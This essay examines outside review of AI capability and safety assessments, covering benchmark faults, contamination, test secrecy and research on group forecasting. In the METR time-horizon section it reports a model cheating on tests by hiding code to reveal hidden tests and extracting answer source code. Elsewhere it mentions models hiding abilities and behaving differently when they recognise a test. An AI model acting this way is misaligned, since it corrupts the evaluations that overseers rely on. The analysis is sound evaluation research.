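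The six reviewers disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, a faulty release of trading software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In each case, a single bad change that nobody had tried to hide got past ordinary checks and into an important system. A model might therefore cause similar harm deliberately without exceptional stealth.

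The strength of these examples depends on what counts as severe harm. DeepMind's paper did not define it, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. CrowdStrike's losses meet that definition, but Knight Capital's are less than half the required amount, so one of the reviewers' two main counterexamples does not meet their own definition. In other work, DeepMind has described severe harm as serious enough "to significantly harm humanity", and it could reasonably argue that neither incident was that bad. The reviewers were still right that nobody can assess the claim properly until DeepMind defines severe harm.

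Some of their criticisms don't depend on the definition. DeepMind had written that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. It labelled the support for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. DeepMind also didn't make clear whether "internal deployment" in the safety case meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Nor did it specify what observations would invalidate the safety case, even though developers try to improve some of the abilities in question.

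The reviewers then judged DeepMind's evidence to be moderate for the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show the two abilities on the tests DeepMind had designed, but weak for the more important claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model was hiding its abilities. The reviewers did not publish numerical estimates because the necessary probabilities would have been highly subjective.

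The main text of the review reports no reply from DeepMind, and it isn't clear what DeepMind would have needed to change. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini or was only exploratory research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision and concluded that it had important gaps. They didn't claim that Gemini could scheme, so DeepMind's verdict may still be correct.

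### The cost in time

METR's review of the automated-research claim took about two months from its formal start on 6 March to publication, but METR found most of the faults early. It sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March, 19 days after the start, and a full draft on 14 April. The remaining time was spent on exchanges with Anthropic, the second version and Anthropic's checks before publication. If METR had started before the release, it might have delivered the list in time to affect the decision. However, it had a head start, because Anthropic had already answered more than two dozen of its questions during the sabotage review.

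By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, so a three-month review may finish just as the next report comes out. Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, was allowed to request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so. In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" but said it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements in its models.

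The DeepMind review was even slower. Six people worked on it about one day a week for three months, and they published it in April 2026, ten months after the date on Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card. They think closer contact with DeepMind would have saved some of this effort, because they could have rejected the safety case early, asked for the missing information and continued from there instead of reconstructing much of it themselves.

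Only the gpt-oss reviewers were involved early enough to change the experiments on which the developer based its decision. They managed this by accepting a narrow task, in which they could improve the measurement but had no mandate to question the release. They also couldn't learn from how people used the model after its release.

### Why finding faults isn't proof of greater accuracy

A few of these corrections clearly made an assessment more accurate. Blank answers should not be counted as "no", and fixing a test known to overestimate performance makes its score more accurate. Both errors could be checked without knowing what the model could really do. Most of the other criticisms are about whether the evidence was strong enough, and an assessment can be correct even when the evidence given for it is weak.

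A serious fault in an assessment may reveal little about whether its verdict is wrong. Suppose developers judge 100 models to be below a dangerous threshold and are wrong about 10 of them. If reviewers find serious faults in 80% of the assessments, whether the verdict is right or wrong, then 10% of the criticised verdicts are wrong, the same share as among all 100. The criticism may be fair, but it doesn't help identify the dangerous models. If reviewers instead find serious faults in the assessments behind 90% of the wrong verdicts and 50% of the right ones, they criticise 9 wrong verdicts and 45 right ones. The criticism is then useful, but still only about 17% of the criticised verdicts are wrong.

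Some of the DeepMind reviewers' objections are close to the first case. The reviewers argue that behavioural tests alone can't provide enough assurance for a deployment that could cause severe harm. If they are right, the objection applies to every safety case built on such tests, even when the model is harmless. METR's objection to the "below 50%" option is similar, since the option would have been just as uninformative if the model had been dangerous.

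*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) used only public documents to examine Anthropic's claim that this model could not replace the rare expertise needed to make a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic but thought the evidence was thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human-run tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test of biological design, human participants had up to two or three hours, which would cost roughly $300 to $750 at the wages quoted in the review. The model had a GPU and a million tokens, which were worth about $50. The reviewers suspected that a larger budget would have raised the model's score, and they asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with the budget.

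METR's two reviews of Opus 4.6 and the review of Mythos 5.1 all agreed with the developer's verdict. This is limited evidence that reviewers rarely reverse verdicts, because even if they reversed 63% of them, three independent reviews would all agree with the developer about 5% of the time. Two of these reviews also had the same reviewer and model, so they may not be independent. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the automated-research claim, so published reviews may be milder than reviews in general.

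Agreement would also be likely if the verdicts were correct. None of the reviewers believed that the model was near the threshold, where a review is most likely to change a verdict. Reviewers would provide better evidence if, before the release, they wrote down a probability that the verdict is wrong, using only what the developer knew at the time. METR's statement that it would "likely disagree" without the later evidence comes closest to this, but METR made it after three months in which nothing had gone wrong.

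## Errors that all evaluators share, and what publishing the tests does to them

New reviewers often use existing tests. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, the developer and its harshest critic will both mark the same correct answers as wrong, and averaging their scores won't remove the error. Some evaluation researchers think the science of testing AI is still so immature that the main weakness is the measurement methods. If so, changing who does the measuring may not help much.

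NPR quotes several researchers with such doubts. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, said that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. She thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex, because an agent with tools varies in more ways than a chatbot, and a group of agents in more ways still. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

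None of the three is quoted as saying that outside review is pointless. Reuel noted that academics, government agencies and civil society can also act as evaluators. Mallen thinks tests have produced fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat to pursue goals beyond the task they are given. Selsam worries mostly about how models tend to behave, although a model that recognises a test could also hide an ability. Conrad Stosz, chair of the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, was more favourable and considers evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety. The pessimistic conclusion depends on whether scrutiny can find the errors that all evaluators share, and it has recently found many.

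### Faulty tasks in two programming tests

SWE-bench Verified is a programming test that OpenAI made in 2024 from an older public benchmark. Each task gives the model a real bug report from an open-source project, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

Many of the 500 tasks turned out to be faulty anyway. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's review of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that was missing from the task description. One test checked for a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used another name failed.

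Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The apparent slowdown in progress may have been partly due to models approaching that 83.6% limit.

This audit would mostly have found errors that lowered the model's score. OpenAI checked tasks that its model had trouble passing, and a test that accepts wrong answers is easy to pass, so it would seldom have been in the sample. The company had no similar check for errors that raised the score.

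OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation within five months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that led OpenAI to withdraw it. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately. The researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The 445 unflagged tasks did not get this review, so the true share may be higher.

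Both benchmarks were public, so anyone could have done these audits. The audits support publishing tests, but because a developer did them, they don't show that outsiders find more errors than developers do. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look for faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that in an index run by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests. Readers can check the tasks themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's motives. In one task, the instructions specify a single space where the hidden test requires two.

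Outsiders had already acted on a different fault. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June 2026 because some models were copying the correct fix from a project's stored history, which CAIS had prevented in its own tests. Later that month Cursor, which makes programming software, estimated the effect. According to a post by the vendor Hyrax (2026), Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted web access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer.

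Repeating a test doesn't expose faults like these. CAIS checked its setup by reproducing OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro. The close match was good evidence that both had run the test properly, but it didn't show whether the tasks were sound.

### What 80.3% means if 30% of the tasks are broken

The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It's tempting to subtract the broken tasks and conclude that the model can really do about 50%, or to say that nobody can honestly score above 70%. Neither follows. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the reported score combines two pass rates:

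*80.3% = 0.7 × (pass rate on sound tasks) + 0.3 × (pass rate on broken tasks)*

Only the left side is known. A tester wants the pass rate on sound tasks, but calculating it depends on how often the model passes the broken ones.

| Pass rate on broken tasks | What could cause it | Pass rate on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Broken tasks accept any answer | 71.9% |
| 80.3% | The faults make no difference to the score | 80.3% |
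| 34.3% | Broken tasks reject most right answers | 100% |
| 0% | Broken tasks reject every answer | 114.7%, which is impossible |

If the broken tasks accept wrong answers, the reported score overstates the model's ability by about 8 points. If they reject right answers, the score understates it by up to 20 points, because the model may have solved every sound task. On a test of a dangerous ability, an overstated score would cause a false alarm, and an understated score could hide a real danger.

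The last row shows that a model can pass some broken tasks. Under OpenAI's categories, overly lenient tests were the main fault in only 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents' review, or 9.4% according to the engineers. If the model had passed every sound task, every lenient one and no others, it would have scored about 77% on the agents' labels or 75% on the engineers'. It scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 26 tasks (agents' labels) or 36 tasks (engineers' labels) whose main fault was that they were too strict, vague or misleading.

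A model might pass a test for a missing requirement by guessing the requirement or imitating the project's usual style. But it might also have seen the answer, and we can't tell which from the score alone. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may also have missed some lenient tests. If it did, the true pass rate on sound tasks could be lower than the table suggests.

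### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

FrontierMath had a similar problem, but its questions were mostly secret; Epoch AI has published only twelve. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. A month later, Epoch AI released a new version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an account of the update by the consultancy Digital Applied, says that earlier human reviews had estimated that around 5% of the problems needed correction.

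FrontierMath's owner therefore found these errors itself, about 18 months after launch. OpenAI had claimed 25% for o3 on the benchmark and Epoch had measured 10%, and people argued at length about computing time and harnesses. Both scores came from a benchmark with these errors, so settling the argument would not have corrected either score.

Digital Applied reports that all models' scores rose after the correction while their ranking stayed similar, which suggests that the old version's errors had mostly caused right answers to be marked wrong. Its most striking example is GPT-5.5, which rose from 35.4% to 72.5% on the hardest tier. The correction probably can't explain all of that rise. The first score equals 17 of the 48 unpublished problems. Epoch corrected 12 problems in this tier and removed 7, which leaves 41 unpublished. If GPT-5.5 kept all 17 successes and gained every corrected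 problem, it would have solved 29 of 41, or 71%. It is unlikely to have gained all 12, so different test settings or luck probably contributed as well.

AI helped in both companies' reviews, and OpenAI says better models have made flaws in tests easier to detect. This weakens one argument for publication, since an owner can now use AI to check a secret test that few people may read. But human reviewers still matter, as in the SWE-bench Pro audit, where the engineers marked 49 more tasks as broken than the agents did.

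### Three time horizons from one set of runs

Even when the tasks are sound, testers have to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one case, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

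METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could. Discarding the attempts is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

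A more independent evaluator with the same data would face the same choice. It might help to rewrite the instructions, close the loopholes and run the tasks again, since METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had measured and shared, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

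Publication kept readers from being misled about the measurement's precision, though it didn't make the measurement more accurate. Someone who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know that a different rule for handling cheating could raise that figure more than twentyfold.

### How published questions reach a model

Publishing a test's questions helps critics find faulty ones, but it also exposes them to software that collects training data. If the questions or answers get into that data, the test is contaminated, and a model can recall what it was supposed to work out. Suppose a model can answer 40% of a certain kind of question and has memorised the answers to a fifth of a published test. It scores 20 points on the memorised questions and 32 on the rest (40% of 80), for a total of 52%. If the threshold is 50%, everyone who uses the test will flag the model, although its actual ability is 10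 points below the threshold.

OpenAI noticed contamination in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had identified as almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which software version had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each task, trying different ways to make them recall it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Because GPT-5 could see the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

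Recall like this is fairly direct evidence. Testers can also compare results on old and new questions. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a case in which GPT-4 solved all ten of a set of older Codeforces programming problems and none of ten recent ones. If the two groups were equally hard, a split this extreme in favour of the old problems would occur by chance about once in 185,000 times. Another method is to hide part of a question and see whether the model can fill it in. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that GPT-4 could supply a missing answer option in 57% of cases on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test.

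Comparing scores on published and withheld questions is less conclusive when the differences are small. Among the 290 easier FrontierMath problems, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on those OpenAI had than on the rest. Epoch AI had withheld the solutions to only 53 of the 290, so the gap would have had to be about 15 points to be statistically significant. A leak that raised a score by 10 points could therefore change an evaluation's conclusion without being distinguishable from chance.

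### Secret questions with a public design

Truong and colleagues, most of whom are at Stanford, propose keeping a benchmark's content secret and publishing its design. The content includes the questions, the answers and the rules for scoring responses. The design is what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

Truong and colleagues base their argument for secrecy on economic models of people who adapt to how others judge them. A company that knows only the chemistry questions will count can neglect biology, but it has to work on both if the tester says that one of the two will count without saying which. In one of the models they cite, this uncertainty can work better than any transparent rule when the company dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the tester does. They acknowledge that transparency can be better in some models, especially if companies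 respond by actually improving their products.

They also compare the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with four AI benchmarks. The SAT keeps its current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. AI test questions are harder to keep secret, because testing a commercial model usually means sending every question to the developer's servers, where the company could record it. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, avoids fixed questions, but companies can exploit its known scoring system. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of a model there and published only the best.

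The paper has no experiment comparing the accuracy of secret and public tests, so it is better evidence for how secrecy might help than for how much. FrontierMath was already close to what the paper recommends. Epoch keeps nearly all the problems private and publishes its prompt, token limits and code. That did not prevent errors in 42% of the problems, because outsiders can't check the answers to problems they haven't seen.

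Wohnig and colleagues propose letting outsiders read some of the questions after the test. Before the test, its writers would publish a hash of the questions and answers, a short code that changes if anyone edits them. Models would then take the test under identical conditions. Afterwards, the test writers would reveal a random selection of questions so that others could check them against the hash and look for mistakes. The writers would also replace some questions in each round.

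The random selection could be small. If Epoch had drawn 12 problems at random from the original 350, the chance that all of them were sound would have been well under 1%. Even if reviewers recognised only half of the faulty ones, they would have had about a 94% chance of noticing at least one, and would then have known to check the rest. The main drawback is that reviewers find the mistakes only after the scores have been published, perhaps after a developer has used those scores to decide on a release.

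*Closed-Source Evaluations*, a short forum post about tools that inspect a model's internal workings, argues that "Public tripwires are no tripwires", because developers will train their models to avoid them. It proposes much more secrecy, with evaluators telling a company that its model failed but not what it failed. This would make the test harder to game, but it would also prevent the developer from contesting the result. If the secret tests had error rates like those of SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath, a company might have to hold back a model because of a faulty test it was never allowed to see.

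### Why a cipher survives publication

Cryptographers publish their designs and invite anyone to attack them. In 2016 NIST, the American standards agency, asked for encryption methods that could withstand attack by a quantum computer, and accepted 69 candidates into the first round. One of them, SIKE, let two people agree on a secret key. It survived more than four years of public analysis, and in July 2022 NIST kept it as one of four candidates for further study.

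Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Belgian university KU Leuven published an attack on SIKE. SIKE's users had to reveal some extra points on their curves, and Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to reconstruct the secret route from those points. Their program broke the smallest version submitted to NIST in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers accepted that the scheme was insecure.

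This is a good example of contested review working. Two outsiders found a flaw that the designers and NIST had missed, and anyone could confirm it by running the program. But finding the flaw took more than four years, and AI developers replace their models within months. The case is also a reason for caution about claims that a model lacks an ability, since the model may appear incapable until somebody finds the right way to elicit the ability, just as SIKE appeared safe until somebody found the right attack.

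SIKE's flaw existed before SIKE was published. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, because the only secret is the key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a user can generate a new one almost instantly, so an attacker who has studied the method for years still can't predict the next key. But the answer to a test question is the same for every model that takes the test, so publishing it makes the test less accurate even if the question has no flaws.

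A test's specific questions are most like the key, and its design is most like the published cipher. The comparison supports the division that Truong and colleagues propose, except that questions take far more work to replace than keys. Each problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier took a mathematics professor or postdoctoral researcher several weeks to develop, according to Digital Applied. Testers can easily produce new versions by changing the details in a template, but a model may learn the template without acquiring the broader skill.

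How often testers can publish their tests therefore depends on the subject. Programmers keep writing software with new flaws, which gives testers of hacking ability a steady supply of material, such as the 20 vulnerabilities that OpenAI used for Astra. Biology tests take longer to replace, because every question in TroubleshootingBench began with a scientist writing out a procedure from their own laboratory work.

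## Whether group deliberation makes forecasts more accurate

Outside reviewers look for faulty questions and judge what the results mean. The case for contested review depends on the assumption that people judge better after hearing from others who disagree. Psychologists have mostly tested this assumption with forecasts and factual questions, because they can check the answers. Many of the tests use structured deliberation, in which group members estimate separately, exchange reasons under set rules, and estimate again.

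### How to score a probability

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over questions, so lower is better. Suppose a cautious forecaster and a bold one predict the same three events:

| Event | Outcome | Cautious forecast | Squared error | Bold forecast | Squared error |
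|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| B | 1 | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 40% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Brier score | | | 0.137 | | 0.274 |

The bold forecaster was nearly perfect on two events but confidently wrong about the third. That one mistake makes the score worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% every time. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

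### Forecasters alone and in teams

The best evidence that discussion helps comes from the Good Judgment Project, one of five university groups that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could revise them until each question closed.

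In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 people to one of three arrangements. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some joined online teams of up to 25, where they could share news and criticise one another's reasoning. Within each arrangement, some people took a 45-minute course in probability or in imagining scenarios. In the second year, the researchers dropped the arrangement in which people worked alone but saw others' forecasts, and limited teams to 15 people.

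The table gives the average scores of people who took neither course, grouped by when they made the forecast. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so these are half the published figures.

| Year and arrangement | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
| Year 1, saw others' forecasts | 0.210 | 0.195 | 0.150 |
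| Year 1, team | 0.210 | 0.165 | 0.110 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Year 2, team | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |

Team members forecast more accurately than people working alone in both years, and their advantage was largest in the last week. In the second year, the last-week score of people working alone was equivalent to always giving the eventual outcome a 64% chance, while team members' score was equivalent to 72%. Across all first-year participants, seeing others' forecasts without being on a team improved scores a little, and being on a team improved them more.

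Discussion may not explain all of the teams' advantage, because team members also received instruction in weighing evidence and giving constructive criticism. They also answered fewer questions and updated their forecasts slightly more often, although their advantage remained when the researchers accounted for the timing and number of forecasts. Members who wrote more comments were more accurate, but perhaps only because keen forecasters both comment more and forecast better.

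After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, into five separate teams. These "superforecasters" easily beat everyone else, with a last-week score of 0.035. They also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members. Since none of the 60 went back to working alone, nobody can tell how much they gained from one another.

Teams also made some mistakes worse. One question asked in September 2011 whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their forecasts over the following weeks. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, so the question resolved as "yes". Trained teams scored 0.72, equivalent to a steady 15% forecast, while untrained people working alone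 scored 0.655, equivalent to 19%. This is only one question, and a 15% forecast isn't necessarily wrong when the event happens. But some dangerous AI capabilities might also emerge when most informed people consider them unlikely.

### Why better members may not make a better panel

Mellers and colleagues scored each person separately, but a regulator who consults a panel will use its combined judgement. Discussion can make individual members more accurate while making their combined judgement less accurate.

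Suppose four people working alone give an event probabilities of 90%, 90%, 30% and 30%, and it happens. Their average squared error is 0.25, while the squared error of their average forecast, 60%, is 0.16. If they talk and all settle on 55%, the error is about 0.20 for each person and for the group. Discussion has made the members more accurate on average but the panel less accurate. Both changes follow from the identity behind the case for diverse testers, because discussion removed the variance that had made the average forecast more accurate than the average member.

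The Good Judgment Project's combined forecasts won the tournament in both years, so its teams can't have done much damage of this kind. However, its best formula gave more weight to some forecasters and to recent forecasts, and pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. The victory therefore doesn't show what discussion alone contributed.

### Anonymous estimates and written reasons

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is designed to keep the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, a coordinator tells them what the others answered, and they revise their estimates over several rounds. The average of the last round is the group's answer. Senior or talkative members have less influence than in a meeting, and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

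Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted how often Delphi panels beat the alternatives:

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | No clear difference | Delphi worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of separate estimates | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| An ordinary group discussion | 5 studies | 2 | 1 |

Only five of the 12 studies that favoured Delphi reported a significant improvement, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. In each of the other seven, Delphi was more accurate in most comparisons, or by a margin that chance could explain, or only under certain conditions. The count also doesn't reflect how large each improvement was.

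Many of the studies compared a Delphi panel's last round with its first, so people may have improved just by thinking about the question again. Two research teams checked this by asking some participants to re-estimate without feedback, and these participants did at least as well as the Delphi panels.

In most Delphi experiments, participants see only the group's average estimate. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave people either no feedback, the group's average, or the other members' reasons. Accuracy improved most among those who received reasons. They changed their estimates less than the others did, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer. The others' larger changes were no more likely to be improvements. If capability reviewers respond in the same way, publishing a panel's verdict without its reasoning would mostly lead other reviewers to move towards that verdict.

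To improve accuracy, discussion also needs participants with relevant knowledge, preferably from different areas. In one study, staff from a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over successive rounds on questions about their own field and less accurate on other questions. In another study, all panellists received the same information, and Delphi had no clear benefit. Rowe and Wright recommend five to 20 experts with varied knowledge, but the experiments they cite found no clear differences in accuracy between panels of three and 11.

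Panellists' estimates usually converge over successive rounds, whether or not they become more accurate. In one experiment, accuracy improved until the third round and then declined. Rowe and Wright therefore advise against adding rounds to force a consensus when experts have good reasons for disagreeing.

Much of this research used students, often answering questions such as the diameter of Jupiter, so its findings may not apply well to specialists. Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied that review, adds that the few validation studies often don't describe the relevant conditions, so it is hard to tell which features of the method matter. The evidence still favours some kind of structure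 over an ordinary meeting.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

Some projects ask people to read a published study and predict whether it will replicate, meaning that another team will find the same result in new data. This task is a closer comparison with capability review because, like reviewers of a system card, the forecasters have to decide whether someone else's evidence supports a claim.

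The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne uses the IDEA protocol. Each participant reads a study and privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability that it will replicate. Group members then see one another's estimates and reasons, discuss them, and privately estimate again. According to Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, a formula combines the final estimates, so the group doesn't have to reach a consensus. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, expected this to limit groupthink while still letting people correct misunderstandings.

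In an early trial of the method, 25 participants judged 25 studies, and their combined estimates were on the right side of 50% for 84% of them. Wilkinson and Gould (2026), in *Introducing {aggreCAT}*, acknowledge that the set included some infamous replications, so many participants probably already knew some of the outcomes. This is the same kind of contamination that inflates AI benchmark scores.

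The method did much worse on new material. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) describes how two sets of groups judged claims about the pandemic, 29 of which other researchers then tried to replicate. Groups experienced in evaluating research classified 61% of the 29 correctly, and groups of beginners classified 69% correctly, a difference that chance could explain. Because 19 of the claims replicated, predicting success every time would have classified 66% correctly.

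Discussion also made little difference to the experienced participants' overall forecast. Before it, they expected 64.7% of the claims to replicate, and afterwards they expected 64.8%, which was very close to the actual rate. They had difficulty telling which claims would fail, and their final estimates were only weakly correlated with the outcomes. Beginners changed their estimates more after talking to others.

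A prediction market is another way to combine judgements. Participants buy and sell contracts that pay out if a study replicates, and researchers read the price as a probability. Traders stand to gain from being right, and can respond to the price without hearing anybody's reasons. Mody, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, compare a project that used such markets, along with paid surveys, against repliCATS. Across a collection of 3,000 papers, they could check the predictions against 37 independent replications:

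| Method | Median accuracy | Range | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys and markets | 73% | 68–76% | 0.76 |
| Structured deliberation | 68% | 59–78% | 0.76 |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen study that replicated had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen study that did not replicate, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average. The two methods had equal AUCs. Their accuracy differed by about two of the 37 papers, which is too few to say which method is better.

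Both methods probably did better than guessing. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 49% of 164 papers in the wider research programme replicated. If the 37 papers were similar, predicting the same outcome for all of them would have been right about half the time. The Center also gives success rates of 76% and 78% for the two methods, but these are biased upward because they come from the best-performing metric for each.

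Earlier comparisons suggest that the way people exchange judgements can affect their accuracy. In one project, a simple survey of beliefs predicted 58% of the outcomes correctly, while a market predicted 71%, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. But in another project, on 22 tests of whether established theories applied in new settings, surveys and markets were both right only half the time. Better information can also improve forecasts without any interaction. Laypeople asked to predict whether studies would replicate were right 59% of the time when they read only a short description, and 67% of the time when they also saw how strong the statistical evidence was.

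None of these comparisons isolates what discussion added to the repliCATS forecasts. The dataset described in *repliCATS-SCORE* should make this possible, because it contains each participant's judgements from before and after the discussion. A researcher could combine the judgements from each round with the same formula, then compare the accuracy of the two sets of forecasts on the studies that somebody has since tried to replicate.

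### When seeing other answers does harm

Seeing other people's answers can also make a group more confident without making it more accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked students factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, and had them estimate each answer five times. Some students saw the other members' estimates, or their average, between rounds. These students' estimates became more alike, but the group's average hardly improved, and the true value was more likely to end up near the edge of the group's range or outside it. The students nevertheless became more confident. These effects occurred even though the students earned money for accurate answers.

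Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, reported that the effect of social influence on a group's accuracy depends on who influences whom. When everybody in a network had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate, because people whose first estimates were good tended to revise them less. When one person was connected to everybody else, the group's average moved towards that person's estimate, and it became more accurate only if that brought it closer to the correct answer.

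Deliberation can make a group's average estimate more accurate or less accurate. Suppose the true value is 100 and four people estimate 100, 140, 140 and 160, an average of 135. If the person who said 100 keeps that estimate and the others move halfway towards the average, the new average is about 131, slightly closer to the true value. If everybody moves halfway towards the person who said 160, the average rises to 147.5.

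In capability review, the developer is usually the participant connected to all the others. Outside reviewers often begin with its report, and some use its harness or its advice on elicitation. If the developer underestimates a model's ability, discussion among those reviewers could move them all closer to that low estimate. Reviewers would reduce this risk by recording their own estimates first.

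### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Some organisations try to prevent premature agreement by asking someone to play devil's advocate. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that sincere dissent led other group members to think of more and better solutions to a problem than role-played dissent did. Other work by Nemeth and colleagues suggests that an assigned advocate can prompt people to think of more arguments for what they already believed, perhaps because nobody needs to take the objections seriously.

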